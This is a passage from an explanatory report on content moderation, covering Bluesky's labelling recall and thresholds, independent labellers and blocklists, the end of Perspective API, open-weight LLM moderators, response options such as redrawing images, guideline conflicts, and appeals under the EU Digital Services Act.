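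In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers considered 27 harmful, and Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, a recall of 0.22. Because the sample is small, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.11 to 0.41. Majumdar and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, reported a recall of 0.12. All six labels were of kinds that Bluesky applies automatically. Moderators mostly see what users report, so human review at the end of a pipeline catches few of the harms that no earlier step detected.

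Thresholds caused some of the misses. Hive, Bluesky's outside supplier, scores each image on 128 visual classes, and Bluesky's published rules use 16 of them. A self-harm score, for example, must reach 0.96 to trigger a label. The researchers examined 36 harmful image posts the system had missed. In 22 of them, a relevant score was at least 0.55 but below the threshold, and in the other 14 the high scores were in classes the rules didn't use. Lower thresholds would catch more of these posts, but the audit didn't measure how many harmless ones they would also catch. Bluesky published the rules in 2024 and may have changed them since.

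Independent labelling services form the second layer. Anyone can run one, and users who subscribe to it get its labels in addition to Bluesky's own. Bluesky's *Labeling Services Microgrants*, which announced funding for some of these services, says that no single company can get safety right for every culture and community. One service, Blacksky Moderation, says in the software directory Ecosyste.ms that its purpose is to create a safe space for Black community building.

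*Open or Blocked Skies?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026) reports that 307 labelling services, including Bluesky's, were active by April 2025. The independent services had issued 34.5 million labels and the official ones 12.3 million. Not all of these labels concern harm. For example, software developer Simon Willison describes a service that marks accounts whose owners attended private schools. Only subscribers see an independent service's labels, so these services have the same limit as personal filters.

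Sokoto and colleagues also studied Bluesky's shared blocklists, which hide every account on a list from its subscribers. They trained a separate classifier for each of 858 lists to predict which accounts were on it. More than 90% of these beat a single classifier that predicted whether anyone had blocked an account. This suggests that different lists apply different standards that a model can learn. However, the classifiers labeled accounts rather than posts, and some lists cover subjects that are easy to recognize, such as cryptocurrency, so the result is only weak evidence that a model can learn a subtle definition of harm.

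### Tools for smaller platforms

Many smaller sites have relied on Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a comment is. Its developers trained it on people's ratings of whether a comment was likely to make someone leave a discussion. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the API's last day is 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool.

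There is little public evidence of where Perspective's users have gone. Discourse, which makes forum software, had a plugin that sent posts to Perspective. In a support thread, its staff recommend a newer plugin, in which a general language model sorts posts according to instructions from the forum. Forums that switch therefore replace a generic classifier with their own written policies. The staff say customers already use the newer plugin because it can adapt to "the specificities of each community". One forum owner replied that an older Gemini model had not been good enough, and the staff suggested a newer version.

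A small platform can also run a model itself, which keeps members' posts off other companies' servers. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, tested three open-weight models, each small enough to run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Using Bluesky's one-sentence definitions of rudeness, intolerance and threats, these models were about as accurate as four commercial ones.

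When rude posts are rare, such a model is not precise enough to remove posts on its own. On posts where all the human labellers agreed, the seven models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the others. If 1% of a forum's posts were rude, a model with the best of both figures would have a precision of about 20%, meaning that only about one in five of the posts it flagged would be rude.

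### Blocking, labelling, warning or redrawing

The right response to a flagged item depends partly on what a false alarm would cost.

| Response | What it does well | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops everyone from seeing the item | Silences someone or denies a user a legitimate picture |
| Label | Lets readers choose what to hide | Marks the author unfairly |
| Warn the author before posting | Prevents some harm without removing anything | A short interruption |
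| Redraw an AI-generated image | Replaces a bad depiction with a better one | Some computing time and delay |

Bluesky mostly labels content rather than removing it. In 2025 it applied about 295,000 "rude" labels and removed about 32,000 items under the corresponding policy. It also tries to let users fix problems themselves. When a user reports a list with an abusive title, software hides the list from everyone except its creator, who can rename it and appeal. Bluesky used to delete such lists, which destroyed the creator's work.

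Bluesky has also experimented with putting toxic replies behind an extra click. Daily reports of antisocial behaviour then fell by about 79%. Some of that fall may be because people don't report replies they never see, although the change was meant to reduce what people see.

Discourse's Perspective plugin could warn an author whose draft scored above a threshold, which its documentation suggested setting at about 0.85. The documentation recommended a threshold above 0.9 for reporting published posts to moderators. The lower threshold for warnings makes sense because the author can ignore a mistaken warning.

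A weak classifier becomes much more useful when the generator can redraw flagged pictures. Suppose the generator uses the dwarfism classifier and redraws each flagged picture until one passes. If every attempt has the same 37.5% chance of being harmful, the classifier passes 46% of pictures, and only about 4% of those are harmful. The generator draws an average of 2.2 pictures per request. Wrongly flagging 29% of harmless pictures would be intolerable if the classifier were blocking users' photographs, but here it mainly adds computing time. The gain would be smaller if the generator kept repeating the same fault.

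The method still needs a classifier with good recall. If the classifier performed as GPT-4o did on the blind guideline with examples in the prompt, redrawing would cut the share of harmful pictures only from 32% to about 24%.

Blocking is a particularly poor response to representational harm by an image generator. If the service blocks most requests for pictures of blind people because the generator draws them badly, blind people disappear from its pictures, which is itself a form of erasure. After several failed attempts, the service could instead show the best picture with a note about the fault, and record the request so that developers can improve the generator.

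### When guidelines conflict

Two communities' guidelines can conflict over the same item. Suppose a forum for disabled people lets members call each other "cripples", while a disability charity prohibits the word on its page. If someone copies a forum post containing the word to the charity's page, the simplest solution is for each community to apply its own guideline to its own copy, so the post stays up in the forum and comes down from the page.

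No single community owns a public feed. If one affected group's guideline prohibits a post and another's explicitly protects it, the platform should not automatically block the post based on either guideline. It can label the post for readers who have chosen the stricter guideline, or ask a reviewer to decide whether the post breaks the common minimum. If the second guideline doesn't mention the subject, there is no conflict, and the platform can apply the first within its agreed scope.

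Before a guideline takes effect, platforms can look for conflicts with other guidelines by running the same few hundred items through every guideline that might apply and reading the items that get opposite results. Baracaldo and colleagues hope that a standard format for written policies will help organisations detect conflicts, but they report no test of this.

Legal requirements override community choices. Bluesky runs separate labelling services for five countries. Each service applies by default to anyone connecting from that country, and users cannot turn it off. In 2025 the German service issued 68 labels, the Turkish one 31 and the Brazilian one 16, nearly all of them to hide a post or account.

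A guideline can also suppress the speech of the people it is meant to protect. A blind photographer might post a self-portrait in a blindfold to mock how sighted people imagine blindness. The rule against eye coverings was a response to faults in AI-generated pictures, but a platform that also applied it to photographs would remove the self-portrait. Each guideline should therefore state which kinds of content it covers, where it applies, and whether it applies to members' own posts, so that the router can enforce those limits.

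Even a well-scoped guideline can give a few people a lot of power. On Bluesky, 79 people created the hundred most popular blocklists, which account for 66% of subscribers. Sokoto and colleagues found that 32% of the accounts on blocklists had never posted, including some on lists meant to stop spam. A list's owner can add accounts after people subscribe, without anyone's approval. If a community's guideline affects other people's posts, a second person should have to approve changes to it, and the platform should check how often it flags the community's own members under that guideline.

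### Reasons, appeals and new versions

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) makes explanations and appeals legal duties. Article 17 requires a hosting service to tell users why it removed or restricted their content. The explanation must identify the rule, the relevant facts, and any use of automated tools in the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms to offer an internal complaints system in which qualified staff supervise the decisions, so software cannot decide an appeal alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Micro and small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21 but not from Article 17.

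These duties cover decisions under a platform's own terms as well as decisions about illegal content. According to the European Commission, 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. A platform that enforces a community's guideline would therefore probably have to include the guideline in its terms and cite it when explaining a decision. "This picture breaks rule 3 of the blind guideline, version of 1 March" would tell the user much more than "This picture is unsafe". In disputed cases, a reviewer should confirm that the cited rule applies, since models' explanations can be unreliable.

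The Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the law took effect. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Neither figure is an overall error rate, since people are more likely to appeal decisions they think are wrong. A community classifier with a precision of 0.66 would be wrong about roughly a third of the content it flags, so many of its decisions would be worth appealing.

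Some outside bodies also hear complaints about content that platforms leave up. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists these among the disputes the Centre accepts, along with removals and suspensions. A blind person could therefore challenge a platform's refusal to act on a demeaning picture, but the challenge would be much stronger if the platform had adopted a guideline against such pictures.

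An appeal is of little use if the reviewer can't see the item. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, the Appeals Centre complains that in account suspension cases, platforms usually can't or won't supply the content it requests. A pipeline should keep the item, the context the classifier received, the score, the threshold and the version of the guideline until the time for an appeal has passed.

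Bluesky has a person review every appeal, and 267,509 users submitted at least one in 2025. The September 2026 audit found 206,724 reversed labels on posts, most of them kinds that are applied automatically. For rudeness and intolerance labels, the median reversal came about two weeks after the post appeared. Appeals under community guidelines could go first to a member who did not write the rule, because a member is better placed to judge whether the item breaks it. Platform staff could hear the second appeal, because they are better placed to judge whether the rule treats outsiders fairly.

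Reversed decisions also show where a guideline needs work. If reviewers keep restoring pictures of blindfolded athletes, the exception for sport may be unclear, or the classifier may not be applying it. The community can draft a revision, run the old and new versions on the same test items, and publish the decisions that would change. Bluesky took six months to revise its guidelines in 2025 and received more than 14,000 comments from users. A small community could revise its guidelines in a few weeks, plus any time needed for retraining.

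Each version of a community's definition needs a date because appeals can arrive after a rule has changed. The reviewer should first check whether the platform applied the old version correctly, to decide whether the user broke a rule at the time, and then use the new version to decide whether the item can go back up.
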